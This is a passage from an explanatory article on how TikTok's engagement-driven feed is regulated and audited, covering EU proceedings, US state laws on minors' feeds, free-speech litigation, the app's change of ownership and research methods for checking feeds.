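Removing viewing time would change the feed a great deal. Among the TikTok users who donated their histories, the least personalised quarter liked only 3% of their videos. For someone in that quarter, a feed that learned only from likes would get about 30 pieces of evidence from 1,000 videos, instead of the current 1,000. The feed would take longer to find Carla's interest in baking and to respond to what she watched on a bad evening. The rule would also have to cover finishing, skipping and replaying a video, since a platform works these out from the seconds watched.

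Relying on explicit signals would not end rabbit holes either. The Commission's description includes people who repeatedly like videos about weight loss, and a like is an explicit signal. Someone who feels miserable may sincerely like sad videos, and limiting repetition would help that person more than changing the signals.

TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", as AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reported.

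The Commission has not made a final decision. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and respond in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. It may then issue a decision, with a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Press reports differ on whether that means TikTok's turnover or ByteDance's. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. The investigation has already lasted more than two years (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). A separate inquiry covers Facebook and Instagram.

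### Different defaults for minors

Adults in Europe have to turn off profiling themselves. Several governments want stronger protection for children, who may be less likely to turn it off and easier to harm.

The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that platforms give minors' feedback a lasting effect and let minors reset their feeds completely and permanently. The Commission considers the guidelines when it judges whether a platform has met its duties toward minors. After a permanent reset, the old profile stays deleted, but a teenager whose viewing hasn't changed may soon build a similar one.

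In September 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision. Its effect will depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted, because under a literal reading a platform could comply by adding a few interests that users select to a feed still based mostly on watch time.

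New York and California restrict profile-based feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. Both states call these "addictive feeds", but addiction is not part of either definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions*, the law covers feeds that select or order users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device, unless an exemption applies.

| | New York: SAFE for Kids Act | California: SB 976 |
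|---|---|---|
| Profile-based feed for a minor | Only with a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent |
| Other limits | No night-time notifications without consent | One hour a day on such a feed by default, which a parent can change |
| Posts by accounts the minor chose to follow | Exempt, with conditions | Exempt |
| Search results and private messages | Exempt | Exempt, with conditions for search |
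| Age checks | From January 25, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |

These exemptions nearly write the difference between a social graph and an interest graph into law. Suppose Ana is 15 and lives in New York. An app can show her the latest posts from her ten friends without asking her parents, because she expressly asked for those people's posts. The app needs her parents' consent to recommend a stranger's pottery video based on her having finished two others.

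New York's law distinguishes what a minor asked to see from what a platform inferred, whether the posts come from friends or strangers. Its exemption for followed accounts applies only if the platform doesn't also use other information about the user to select or order their posts. Facebook's old EdgeRank formula would fail that test, because it used Ana's past comments to decide whose posts came first. Showing the same posts in date order would be allowed.

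New York exempts express requests for specific posts, a creator's posts, and a page or group, but it doesn't list standing requests for a topic. So if Ben asked his feed for "more pottery" or "no diet videos", it is unclear whether the platform could act on this without a parent's consent. He could still search for pottery each time.

New York's attorney general published the final rules on July 28, 2026. They apply to platforms where such feeds take up at least 20% of monthly users' time on the platform over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, objects in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that no platform can know in advance whether it will reach 20%. That is true, although companies track this kind of figure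 closely. Meta, for example, told a court what share of users' time went to friends' posts, to the nearest percentage point.

NetChoice also warns that checking ages means collecting sensitive information from everyone, including adults. New York partly addresses this by requiring at least one method that doesn't need a government ID.

#### The free-speech objection

The companies' most serious legal argument is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects their choice of what to show people as a form of speech. A newspaper's editors express something when they decide what goes on the front page, and the platforms say they do the same when they decide what goes in a feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some compiling of other people's posts as protected expression, but did not decide whether feeds that respond to users' behaviour are protected too.

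In 2024 a federal judge, Edward Davila, declined to block the feed provisions of California's law. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), holding that the law was not too vague, though it found a separate rule about displaying like counts probably unconstitutional. The court also said that judges would have to examine each platform's feed individually. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases.

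Davila ruled against all three on August 5, 2026. TikTok had argued that its feed conveys the message that a video fits the company's values and that the user will probably find it informative or entertaining. Davila answered in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the companies leave that judgment to software that predicts what will keep each user engaged. He called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Employees had chosen engagement as the goal, but that did not change his conclusion.

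A feed's order reflects the company's priorities as well as the viewer's behaviour, so "mirror" is a poor description of it. In the earlier example with two videos, lowering the weight of a like changed which one came first, although neither Ben nor the videos had changed. This doesn't settle the legal question, since a company can have priorities without expressing a message. A rule against hateful posts looks much more like an editor's choice than a weight that brings people back more often, which may be only a business decision.

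The provisions have survived so far. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend them while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California filed its defence on October 6, arguing that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). NetChoice calls New York's law unconstitutional for reasons similar to the companies', so the outcome in California could matter there too.

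Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, whichever kind of feed the platforms use.

### Changing the owner

The United States treated TikTok as a national security issue. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the American app or see it banned, because Congress feared that the Chinese government could use it to collect data or influence what Americans watch. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the app. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture said it would retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and that Oracle would secure the algorithm.

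Retraining changes the numbers inside the model, but not necessarily what the value formula rewards. If the formula still favours viewing time, a new owner's feed will respond to Carla's bad evening much as the old one did. The word "retrain" also doesn't specify how much of ByteDance's original design remains. New owners could remove one possible source of political influence and introduce another, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement of a new structure whether either has happened.

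The change also makes older audits less useful. The gaming and food accounts that Baumann and colleagues ran in 2024 appeared to be in the United States, so they measured a recommender that the venture has since said it would retrain. To learn what retraining did, researchers would need to rerun the script now, both in the United States and in a country the venture does not cover. Comparing the two would help separate the effects of retraining from changes that TikTok made everywhere.

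### Four ways to check a feed

These laws set different kinds of requirements, and each kind takes different evidence to check. Outsiders can run a few test accounts to see whether a feed offered without profiling ignores what the user watches. They would need data about real teenagers to find out whether a safeguard protects vulnerable ones.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
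|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Whether a behaviour changes what an account receives | How many people behave that way, and how the videos affect them |
| Data donation | What real volunteers saw and did | People who didn't volunteer, and the cause of any pattern |
| Access to platform data | How common a pattern is among all users, including small groups | Causes, unless the platform ran an experiment |
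| Internal experiments | What a design change does to real users | Any effect the company didn't measure |

Sock-puppet accounts are well suited to checking compliance with Article 38 and the state laws. Researchers could create two accounts that follow the same people, have one watch every diet video and the other skip them all, then turn profiling off on both. If the platform complies, the two feeds should then match, apart from chance differences. To measure those differences, researchers would need several more accounts that behave identically. Boeker and Urman found that chance differences were large in their tests of the personalised feed.

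Researchers have audited what TikTok shows 13-year-olds by registering accounts run by software as children's accounts. If platforms verify ages properly, as New York and California want, researchers may need the platforms' cooperation or real teenagers to test whether protections for minors work.

**Data donation** shows real exposure but can easily miss rare cases. Suppose one teenager in 200 gets a feed full of diet videos. A random sample of 347 people, the number whose records Vombatkere and colleagues studied, would contain fewer than two of them on average, and the chance of finding none would be

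(1 − 1/200)³⁴⁷ ≈ 0.18

That is nearly one in five. Real samples also aren't random, and someone with an eating disorder may be especially unwilling to share a viewing history.

**Access to platform data** could solve the problem of numbers. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes. They can ask for data already public, such as a video's caption and its count of likes. To see who was shown what, they have to apply to a national regulator, which for TikTok is Ireland's, for approval as vetted researchers. They need a project about the risks the law covers, independence from commercial interests and a plan for keeping the data secure. The platform can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

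Vetted access opened only in October 2025. That month, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not met its duty to give researchers access to public data. Even good public data would not reveal a rabbit hole, because it could show that a million diet videos exist but not that one viewer received 300 of them in a week.

Even complete exposure records may not show whether a control works. If people who press "Not interested" see more diet videos than those who don't, the button may be failing, or the people who press it may already have been getting more of those videos. Researchers can adjust for past viewing, but a randomized comparison is much more convincing.

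**Internal experiments** provide that comparison, and platforms run them all the time. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old in that group died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't show what the missing safeguard would have done, but comparing the whole group with other users could show how much the safeguard reduced repeated exposure and, if TikTok had recorded suitable measures, whether people were better off.

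The episode also shows why it is hard to leave such evidence to companies. The experiment that could best establish whether a safeguard works also left millions of people without it, and the public learned of the experiment only through a confidential report. A regulator can demand documents like this one, but not results from tests that were never run. If TikTok measured time in the app but not sleep or mood, its records won't show whether the safeguard affected either.

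The Commission combined several kinds of evidence in the rabbit-hole case, which makes its findings harder to dismiss than those of a scripted audit alone. But it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. TikTok can inspect the case file, but outside researchers can't repeat the tests.

### Why code alone would not be enough

One Commission official told reporters that the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. Publishing a platform's code, as people often ask, would mostly show how the system learns and adds up predictions. The predictions themselves come from applying numbers set during training to one person's history and the videos available at that moment.

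Suppose a platform publishes its whole value formula, in which finishing a video counts 1 and pressing "Not interested" counts −5. The model predicts a 70% chance that Carla will finish a diet video and a 2% chance that she will press "Not interested", so the video scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and ranks above a gardening video that scores 0.50. After a week of online training, the model predicts a 10% chance that she will press "Not interested" on the diet video. Its score falls to 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the gardening video now ranks first, although the code and the published weights have not changed.

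To predict either order, someone reading the code would also have needed the trained model and Carla's history. Even then, they could predict only what she would see next, because what she sees in a month depends on how she responds in the meantime, what creators post and what the model learns from everyone else.

Published code is most useful for checking fixed rules, such as X's filter for muted words. If TikTok treated a one-month pause on diet videos as a fixed rule, outsiders could confirm from the published code that viewing time cannot override it. Researchers would still have to test on real videos whether the filter recognises a diet video that never uses the word "diet".
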